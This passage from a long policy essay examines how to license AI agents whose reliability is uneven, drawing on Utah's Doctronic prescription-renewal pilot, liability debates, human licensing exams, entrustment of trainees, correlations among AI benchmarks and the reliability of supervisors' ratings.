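The bill also treats AI services as authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk. This is a poor fit for unevenly reliable agents, because people often can't identify the agents' failures in advance. The institute argues that patients who wait months for care are already being harmed, and that established professions may use safety rules to keep out competitors. Its summary therefore describes a board that could restrict what AI may do only by a two-thirds vote, but in the bill's text the board only advises and an official decides.

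### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried something close to a provisional licence. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind in the country. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

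The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. All parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Doctronic didn't have to pass an exam, but the agreement has a defined scope and a supervised stage, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the photograph against prescription records in the Surescripts network. She then answers questions about how well the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the case fits the guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment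 plan.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and rules out controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the list includes the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the memo proposes that Doctronic have laboratory results on file before renewing either.

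Physicians review less of the system's work as the pilot proceeds:

1. For the first 250 patients, they review every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Reports differ on the first step. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note, describes it as a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Under the agreement, the count is clearly of patients across the whole list. The list has nine classes, so the law firm's version would require at least 2,250 reviews, far more than the agreement does.

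Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care visits. Both its founders co-wrote the study, which found that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But when an agent's reliability is uneven, success at diagnosing new complaints is weak evidence that the agent can judge whether a long-standing drug still suits a patient.

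### What the first results can show

In May the state released results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. As shares of all requests, the results are:

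| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% |
| AI escalated the case | 19.3% | 8.7% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but Utah has since begun an independent review.

The first physician's 91% approval rate is a fairer figure than the 97% that Fierce Healthcare also reports, which counts recommended renewals approved by at least one of two physicians. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. The 97% implies that the second physician approved about two-thirds of the disputed 9%. If two physicians each independently questioned a random 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99% of them, while both would approve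 only 83%.

Some disagreement between reviewers and the AI is normal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Doctronic analysed the disputed cases for the state and rated none of them worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These are good signs, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they could agree with a wrong recommendation.

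The pilot is also too small to show much about rare mistakes. Even 250 error-free reviews would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, and 1,250 would rule out rates above about 0.24%.

Those limits apply to the list as a whole, and an uneven agent may be much worse with some drugs than with others. Five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients were spread evenly over the drugs, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of these five, and an agent with an error rate of more than a third could still have a perfect record with so few people. Under the law firm's version, physicians would have tested each of the nine classes as heavily as the agreement tests all nine together.

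The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score the system must reach before the next phase. It also doesn't include a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so the pilot can't show whether the AI is safer than an ordinary clinic.

In the third phase, most mistakes would escape review. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, 20,000 renewals would contain 20, and a 5% sample would include one on average. Pharmacists are a further safeguard because they can see which renewals come from the AI and refer any of them to a physician.

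About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that it was still among Utah's pilots on 9 October. The twelve-month agreement, which allows one extension of up to a year, was due to end later that month unless the state extended it.

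In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### The doctors' objections

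Utah's existing body for licensing doctors, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, learned of the pilot only after the system was live. On 20 April, eleven of its fourteen members signed a call for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new side effect may have appeared, and that patients who renew without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

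The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials answered that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. They also suggested that the board should have discussed its letter in a public meeting. The board did so in May, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

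The state's answer is convincing for the first phase, when the AI does little more than prepare a physician's decision. It doesn't settle whether the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot, would be safe. In a June letter to the board that focused on those phases, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that a system is safe to work alone, and that researchers should also look for clinically significant problems the system misses. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe.

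Physicians have an interest in keeping this work, but their point about evidence is still valid. A study could address it by having doctors take a new history from some of the patients, without seeing the AI's version, and comparing the two.

The state's better defence is that ordinary renewals are often careless. In its May memo, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that doctors covering for colleagues approve batches of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and may otherwise run out of medicine. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. It conceded that past records are most useful for long-term illnesses,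 and that the pilot treats these.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Automated renewal can remove these visits, a loss that an error rate would not measure. The agreement preserves some of these visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician.

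Bressman wants AI to be licensed but has criticised how states are doing it. In a *Health Affairs* article that TechTarget quotes, he writes that medicine adopted common standards "to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners". He told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms". Utah's agreement is open to this criticism because the safety protocol attached to it as a schedule is Doctronic's own proposal.

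The office later tightened the terms. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, it proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before the system renews a blood thinner. According to the slides for the board, one drug has come off the list. A limited scope should work this way, although the office set the limits by how dangerous each drug is rather than by where the AI is weak. The pilot would need far more cases per drug to find those weaknesses.

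### Who answers for a mistake

A doctor who seriously harms a patient may be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise. If an agent makes the mistake, the patient might blame the developer, the hospital or the doctor whose name is on the prescription. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue the company. But the state also promises not to discipline doctors who rely on the AI and whose only role is to have their names on the prescriptions it renews.

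Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such a cap removes most of the incentive to prevent rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 causes 20,000 dollars of harm, the average harm is 20 dollars per renewal, but a company that pays at most 200 dollars per claim would expect to pay only 20 cents per renewal. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and its slides list changes to the terms that clarify liability.

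Bressman and colleagues propose that liability depend on how independently the AI works. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions and restricted licences, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy in lower-risk work. This puts the loss on whoever had the best chance of preventing it, provided the supervision is real. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the board's call for suspension, warns that busy clinicians may be pressured to approve AI recommendations quickly. A doctor could then be liable for a review she never had time to do properly.

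The Cicero Institute would require companies to carry insurance, but it would limit damages for things like pain and suffering during the provisional period. The limit is meant to attract companies, but it would also reduce how much they could lose when least is known about their systems.

Utah's latest draft is stricter. Under a bill for 2027 that the office proposed on 24 November, a company would be held responsible for its clinical AI as a healthcare provider would be, with no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The bill would distinguish three kinds of system: those that wait for a clinician's decision, those that act first under an approved protocol, and those that work without meaningful review. Review would count as meaningful only if a clinician had evaluated the particular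 output for the particular patient.

Liability works best when the harm is obvious. A patient who has a bleed after an AI agent renews her blood thinner may well sue, but one who spends a year on a dose that no longer suits her may never find out.

### When the licensed model changes

After an AI agent passes a licensing exam, its developer can replace the model overnight, which has no equivalent for a doctor. Bergman and colleagues would license a specific model in a specific setting, so a new model would presumably need a new licence. The Cicero Institute would license the company. That gives patients someone to sue, but a company's good record with one model is weak evidence about its next. Annual tests may also be too infrequent, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 about four months apart.

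Smaller changes matter too. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its escalations overcautious. The tuned system would approve some cases that the old one escalated, which the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover. Utah's agreement requires written approval for changes to Doctronic's proposal, but doesn't require an updated system to repeat the first phase.

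Licensing boards have one advantage with software, because they can retest each update on past cases, as the bookkeeper can with last year's invoices. Old cases would be a poorer test of how well the new version takes a patient's medical history, because a stored conversation doesn't include answers to questions the patient wasn't asked.

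## How licensing treats uneven skills in people

Licensing copes with uneven skills in people, as proposals to license AI agents assume, but it does so less directly than one might expect. A newly licensed American lawyer may draft a will, negotiate a merger or defend someone accused of murder, although her exam tested very little of that work. This is tolerable partly because people's skills tend to be correlated, and partly because employers, hospitals and insurers restrict what a licensed person does in practice.

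### Adding up the marks

A compensatory rule lets strength in one part of a test make up for weakness in another, while a conjunctive rule sets a minimum for every part. The Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use for lawyers, is compensatory. According to the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Chart 8*, the multiple-choice test counts for 50% of the score, the essays for 30% and the practical tasks for 20%. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* gives the maximum score as 400 points. Each state sets its own passing score.

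Candidates for the American CPA licence must score at least 75 on each of four sections, according to the Virginia Board of Accountancy's *What is the CPA Exam*. A high score on one section therefore cannot make up for a failing score on another. Auditing, financial accounting and taxation are compulsory, and candidates choose the fourth section.

Suppose a candidate scores 90, 85, 80 and 55 on four equally weighted parts. Her average is 77.5, so she passes under a compensatory rule that requires an average of 75 but fails under a conjunctive rule that requires 75 on every part. If the 55 is in taxation, the conjunctive rule protects the clients whose tax returns she would have prepared. The compensatory rule makes more sense if she will never work in tax, or if a colleague will check her returns.

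Under a conjunctive rule, a high score can still offset a low one within each part. Becker's *All You Need to Know About CPA Exam Scores*, a guide from a company that sells exam courses, explains that most sections give equal weight to multiple-choice questions and simulations of real tasks. With simple averaging, a candidate could score 95 on the questions and 55 on the simulations and pass with a 75. An examiner who wants to catch a narrow weakness has to test that skill in a separate part.

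Requiring candidates to pass each part separately creates a different problem, because every score includes some luck. Suppose a candidate's true level in all four parts is one standard error (the typical chance variation in a score) above the pass mark. She has an 84% chance of passing each part but only a 50% chance of passing all four at the first attempt. Under the compensatory rule, she would have a 98% chance, because averaging the four scores cancels much of the luck.

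Retakes make it easier to pass every section. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Passing score; conditional credit* (2026), a candidate keeps credit for each section she passes and has 30 months from the first pass to complete the rest. If the candidate above can retake each failed section once, her chance of passing them all rises to 90%. But retakes also help people who should fail. Someone whose true level is one standard error below the passing mark in a section has a 16% chance of passing it at each sitting and about a 50% chance of passing it at least once in four sittings. The exam therefore measures something closer to pass@k than to pass^k, since one success in each section is enough and the examiners disregard earlier failures.

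Examiners often choose the pass mark by the Angoff method. Each member of a panel of practitioners estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. If the estimates average 0.68 over 200 questions, the pass mark is 136. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) reports that Canada's written medical exam has used a variant of an older method, Nedelsky's. In that method, the judges decide which wrong answers a barely competent candidate would rule out, then assume that the candidate guesses among the remaining answers.

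Both methods depend on the panel knowing what weak candidates are like. An experienced accountant has met many barely competent accountants. A barely competent agent would be much harder to picture, because it might get the hardest questions right and miss some of the easiest. Pass marks also change with circumstances. During the Covid-19 pandemic, North Carolina temporarily lowered the minimum passing score on its bar exam to 268, which applied in July 2020.

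### From tested skills to untested ones

No exam covers a whole profession, so examiners have to infer a candidate's untested skills from the tested ones. The inference works because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores in human samples.

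A good exam result makes a serious weakness in an untested skill unlikely, even though it predicts the level of that skill only roughly. Suppose that the tested and untested skills have a correlation of 0.5 and that both follow bell curves. The best guess for the untested skill is then half as far from the average as the tested one, so a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on the test is likely to be about one above average on the untested skill. The spread around that guess is √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 1 for people in general. She has about a 12% chance of being below average on the untested skill and a 1% chance of being more than one standard deviation below. For a random person, the second figure is 16%.

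Some skills hardly correlate with the ones an exam tests. Tamblyn and colleagues compared Canadian doctors' written exam scores with the scores they got from examiners who watched them communicate with actors playing patients. The correlation was only 0.23, even after correcting for the exams' imprecision. At that level, about a third of doctors who score two standard deviations above average on the written exam would be below average at communicating. Examiners can identify these doctors only by testing communication directly.

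Testing a skill well enough to set a separate minimum for it is expensive. The Canadian exam rated communication in only three or four of its twenty cases, and the scores were unreliable. A strict minimum based on so few cases would fail some good communicators by chance. American medicine added a clinical skills exam in 2004 and dropped it in 2021. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) mentions a petition with 16,000 signatures supporting a call to abolish the American exam, partly because of its cost and the lack of evidence that it made patients safer. British physicians still had to pass a clinical exam with a separate minimum for each of seven skills.

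### Do AI scores share a common factor?

If AI models' abilities correlated as people's do, examiners could use the same inference for agents. Models' test scores appear to correlate even more strongly than people's. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one general factor explained 66% of the variance in language models' scores, compared with the 40–50% they cite for people, but they thought the similarity of the tests might have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks largely measure the same thing.

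Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number could go. They gave each of 179 models a capability C, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D and a slope α, then fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and for 81% on those with more than 40.

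The exceptions followed a pattern. Claude models scored higher than their single number predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one with images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the one with images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyzed much the same data, found that one component captured about half the variance. A second, much weaker component distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models were at one end of it, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

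*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) is the most recent and most careful analysis, and it uses a leaderboard from July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations scored on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Taken at face value, this would make an exam for AI more informative than one for people. A model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark would have less than a 1% chance of being below average on another.

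One good reason not to take it at face value is that these samples mix weak old models with strong new ones. If researchers tested a group of ten-year-olds and doctors, almost any two skills would correlate strongly, but this would be little help in choosing between two doctors. In Zhu's data, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for half the variation in that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to show that the fall was real. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% after reasoning models arrived. Those figures are only suggestive because they come from eight and four models, respectively.

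The correlation may also come from what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A high score would be good evidence that a model can do tasks it wasn't trained for if the world is deep, but almost no evidence if it is contingent. Epoch AI considers Claude's distinctive profile slight evidence for the contingent world.

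Zhu's strictest test doesn't settle this. He predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. A version with three factors accounted for 81%, though its advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The developers also knew about these benchmarks and could have trained for all of them.

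Even a perfect common factor wouldn't make any single model even. Consider three imaginary models:

| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% |

The models' scores in mathematics and clock reading have a correlation of 1, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 40 points lower on clock reading than on mathematics. A buyer can infer from the correlation that the model with the best mathematics score also reads clocks best, but not whether any model reads clocks well enough.

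Examiners do not have to check whether an adult who can do advanced mathematics can read a clock, because people's typical skill levels are common knowledge. With AI models, someone first has to measure the typical level on each kind of task. The common factor then becomes useful, because a new model's mathematics score would predict its clock score. It is of little use for tasks that nobody has measured, which are the ones an exam leaves to inference.

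### What happens after the exam

A professional's scope of practice is the set of tasks that a licence or an employer allows her to perform. An American doctor's licence puts almost no limits on that scope, and would allow a psychiatrist to remove an appendix, but other institutions narrow it.

Specialty boards certify doctors in particular fields. Certification is formally voluntary, although many hospitals and insurers expect it. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025), internists can keep their certification by answering up to 30 open-book questions every quarter, and they receive a pass or fail after five years. From the second year, they also get reports on gaps in their knowledge.

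Hospitals go further and grant privileges procedure by procedure. A surgeon may have privileges for hernia repairs but not for heart operations, and the hospital normally reviews her first cases after it grants a new privilege. Bressman and colleagues propose AI licences that list permitted functions, which makes them closer to these privileges than to a doctor's licence.

Pilots' licences are limited in this way. In the United States, a pilot needs a separate type rating, with its own practical test, to command each type of large or jet aircraft, so a captain with a rating for the Boeing 737 can't captain an Airbus A320 without another. To carry passengers, she must also have made three take-offs and landings in the last 90 days. Airline pilots regularly return to a simulator, where examiners can test how they handle engine failures and other emergencies. A pilot may never meet these in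 ordinary flying, so a good record on routine flights isn't evidence that she can handle them.

### Trusting a trainee one task at a time

The closest human precedent for delegating to an uneven agent is probably the entrustable professional activity, or EPA, which the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. An EPA is a piece of work, such as taking a patient's history, that supervisors can hand to a trainee once they trust her with it. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* (2021) explains that competencies describe a person, while EPAs describe the work that the person must do. It gives the usual scale of five levels:

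1. The trainee may watch but not do the task.
2. She may do it with a supervisor directly overseeing her.
3. She may do it alone, with a supervisor quickly available on request.
4. She may do it with supervision from a distance or afterwards.
5. She may supervise more junior trainees.

The same trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another, so her skill at each determines how independently she can do it. A full description of an EPA also sets limits. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* gives one for occupational therapists that includes the activity's scope, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence supervisors need, and an expiry date.

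Supervisors also adjust their trust to the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a senior student about to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student see her alone and judge the work from the student's report. If the patient is a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, the supervisor may want to be in the room. This approach assumes that the supervisor and the student find the same cases difficult, which is reasonable when both are people.

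Much of the decision depends on the trainee's character. According to *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, an introduction to EPAs for medical physicists, supervisors consider whether a trainee presents results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to ask for help. A trainee who reliably asks for help can work alone despite large gaps in her skills, because she will hand over the cases she can't handle. An agent with poor discrimination can't reliably do this, since it is often as confident when it fails as when it succeeds.

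The system depends on supervisors' judgement, which varies. *Beyond the Numbers*, a study of medical internships, lists several influences on entrustment besides the trainee's competence, including the supervisor's general readiness to trust people and relationship with the trainee. Decisions made during daily work are often implicit and influenced by how much help the clinic needs. Supervisors on a short-staffed ward may therefore judge trainees ready sooner than supervisors on a well-staffed one would.

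### What exam scores predict

Several large studies have linked doctors' exam scores to their patients' outcomes. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) used records of 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's licensing exam score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjusting for factors including the patients' age and illnesses. Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000. The study came from the organisation that manages the exam's data, which has an interest in the result. An earlier analysis with nearly the same finding used the same hospital records.

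Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of specialty exam scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, which is about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The study compared doctors working in the same hospitals, so high scorers getting jobs at better hospitals can't explain the difference.

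The same study also examined the ratings that training programmes gave these doctors at the end of their residency, and high ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings died slightly more often than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about relying on supervisors' impressions without a test, though it doesn't refute EPAs, because the ratings are broader than a decision to entrust a single task.

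Exams can also predict complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec for their first two to twelve years of practice. The authorities upheld 696 complaints against 17% of the doctors. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more upheld complaints. The communication score added information that the written exam missed, as expected from the low correlation between the two.

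In Britain, Wakeford and colleagues linked the postgraduate exam results of tens of thousands of doctors to sanctions by the regulator, which range from warnings to removal from the register. Doctors near the bottom (the 2.5th percentile) were about twelve times as likely to have received a sanction as doctors near the top (the 97.5th). Many sanctions concern conduct and honesty, which the exams barely test, so performance on a tested skill predicted performance on a largely untested one. Low scores still don't justify condemning individual doctors, because only about 1% of British doctors ever receive a sanction and most low scorers never do.

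The risk of a sanction fell steadily as marks rose, with no sudden drop. A pass mark therefore doesn't divide safe doctors from dangerous ones, and moving it a little in either direction would change the risk only a little. These studies also can't show how much harm licensing prevents, because people who fail the exam don't normally practise. During the transition to the new rules, Canada licensed 52 doctors in Tamblyn and colleagues' study who never passed the clinical exam, but that is too few to learn much from.

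The evidence on certificates is weaker than that on scores. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 101,251 heart attack patients in which board-certified doctors more often gave the recommended drugs, but their patients were no less likely to die. Other studies in the review found fewer deaths among certified doctors' patients. In Abulela and colleagues' data, certification had no significant effect after they accounted for exam scores and other differences. A certificate reduces a detailed score to a yes or no, which discards most of what the exam measured.

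### Does licensing improve quality?

Economists usually justify licensing by the customer's ignorance. Suppose three doctors offer treatment worth 100, 60 and 20 to a patient, and could earn 70, 45 and 10 in other jobs. Patients can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value, 60. The best doctor leaves for her other job, the average falls to 40, and the second doctor leaves too. Only the worst doctor remains, and society gains 10 from her work as a doctor instead of in her other job. If a licence excludes her from the start, patients will pay 80, both good doctors stay, and the gain is 30 + 15 = 45. If patients could judge quality for themselves, the gain would be 55, because the third doctor is worth hiring at a low price.

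The economist Hayne Leland analyzed the general case in 1979 and showed that a minimum standard can make people better off in some markets, although it is generally not the best solution. He also concluded that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example, the best doctor would like to exclude the second one too, because she could then charge 100 instead of 80, but the total gain would fall from 45 to 30.

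Carl Shapiro's 1986 model concerns effort as well as ability. Licensing forces professionals to train, and good work costs trained people less, so they have less reason to cut corners. Customers who care a lot about quality benefit, while those who would have accepted a cheaper and worse service lose. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that customers' ignorance can drive out good sellers, but found that this problem alone doesn't justify licensing.

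Studies of actual licensing rules often find no improvement in quality. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, quotes an Obama administration report that found stricter licensing associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists research that found no effect of teacher certification on pupils' test scores, of dental regulation on dental health, or of rules for nurse practitioners on deaths and malpractice suits. It also lists a study of estate agents in which licensing helped. The institute campaigns against licensing. Its *Executive Summary* reports nine of its own comparisons between states with stricter and looser rules, seven of which showed no significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists did better work in New York, where the rules were looser.

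These findings are compatible with the medical ones, because a high scorer can be a better doctor than a low scorer even if another 500 hours of compulsory training would improve neither. Most of the economic studies compare more licensing with less, in places where employers, customers and courts also screen out bad workers.

A study of Uber drivers, summarised in CLEAR's *Research*, compared passengers' ratings and sensor data on driving in New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston before and after it relaxed its licensing rules. It found no consistent benefit from licensing, and the drivers who joined in Houston after the change were as good as those already licensed. Uber sends passengers the nearest available car, so chance largely determines whether they get a licensed driver, which makes the design much better than a simple comparison of two states. But Uber also screens and rates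 its drivers itself, so the study shows only that a licence adds little to those checks. Average ratings would also barely change because of the rare dangerous driver whom a licence is supposed to keep off the road.

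## How employers judge and use uneven performance

An employer sees much more of a worker than an examiner does. A licensing board tests a doctor for a few days, while the hospital that hires her can watch her treat patients for years. Employers typically start people on probation, rate different aspects of their work separately, give them the tasks they do best and put them in teams with colleagues who can do the rest. If these practices work well for people with uneven skills, companies might manage uneven agents in much the same way.

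### Assigning work so that weaknesses don't matter

Suppose a small firm has to draft 100 contracts and reconcile 100 accounts each month. Ana and Ben each have time for 100 of these tasks, and each is bad at one of the two kinds.

| | Contracts correct | Accounts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 60% |
| Ben | 70% | 97% |

If Ana and Ben split both kinds of work equally, about 38 of the 200 jobs go wrong. If Ana drafts all the contracts and Ben reconciles all the accounts, only five do. Two workers who each got 90% of both tasks right would make 20 mistakes, so Ana and Ben do better when they specialize, despite their lower averages (79% and 83.5%). An employer who required 90% on both tasks would have rejected both.

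Employers can also make good use of someone who is worse at everything. Suppose Ana improves to 85% on accounts, and Ben's replacement, Carl, gets 50% of contracts and 80% of accounts right. Ana is better at both, but she still has time for only 100 jobs. With Ana on contracts and Carl on accounts, 22 jobs go wrong, compared with 65 if they swap. Economists say that Carl has a comparative advantage in accounts, because he is least far behind there. *Comparative Advantage, Learning, and Sectoral Wage Determination* (Gibbons, Katz and colleagues, 2005) applies this idea to whole careers. In its model, nobody knows all of a worker's skills at first, and workers change occupation or industry as those skills become clear.

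Ben's weakness at drafting contracts is harmless only while he can avoid them. If one month brings 150 contracts and 50 accounts, he has to draft 50 of the contracts, and the original pair makes about 18 mistakes instead of five. With agents, a company can avoid this problem by running more copies of whichever one drafts contracts well. Comparative advantage then matters mainly for deciding how people should spend their time. But the company still needs to know the numbers in the table, and employers rarely know them even for their own staff.

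### How well supervisors' ratings measure performance

Most employers rely on supervisors' ratings instead. Researchers test the reliability of these ratings by correlating two supervisors' scores for the same employees. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies of overall job performance and ten aspects of it. The average correlation between supervisors' ratings of overall performance was 0.52.

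Later researchers think this figure is too low. In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) object that some studies compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior manager. In 22 samples where both raters supervised the employee directly, they found an average correlation of 0.65. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and also reports 0.65, with less agreement about managers than about other staff. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues provisionally estimate agreement at about 0.80 when two people watch the same work at the same time.

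If ratings follow bell curves, these correlations imply how often two raters would disagree about which of two employees is better:

| Ratings | Correlation | Pairs they would rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors, 1996 estimate | 0.52 | 33% |
| Managers, 2024 estimate | 0.57 | 31% |
| Direct supervisors, ratings for company use | 0.60 | 30% |
| Non-managers, 2024 estimate | 0.68 | 26% |
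| Two raters watching the same work | 0.80 | 20% |

Even the higher estimates leave a lot of disagreement, and much of it comes from the raters. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one data set and 2,142 in another. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of her work, and she also rated herself. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in the first data set and 53% in the second, while the managers' actual performance accounted for only 21% and 25%. These ratings were meant to help managers develop, so they may differ from ratings that decide pay.

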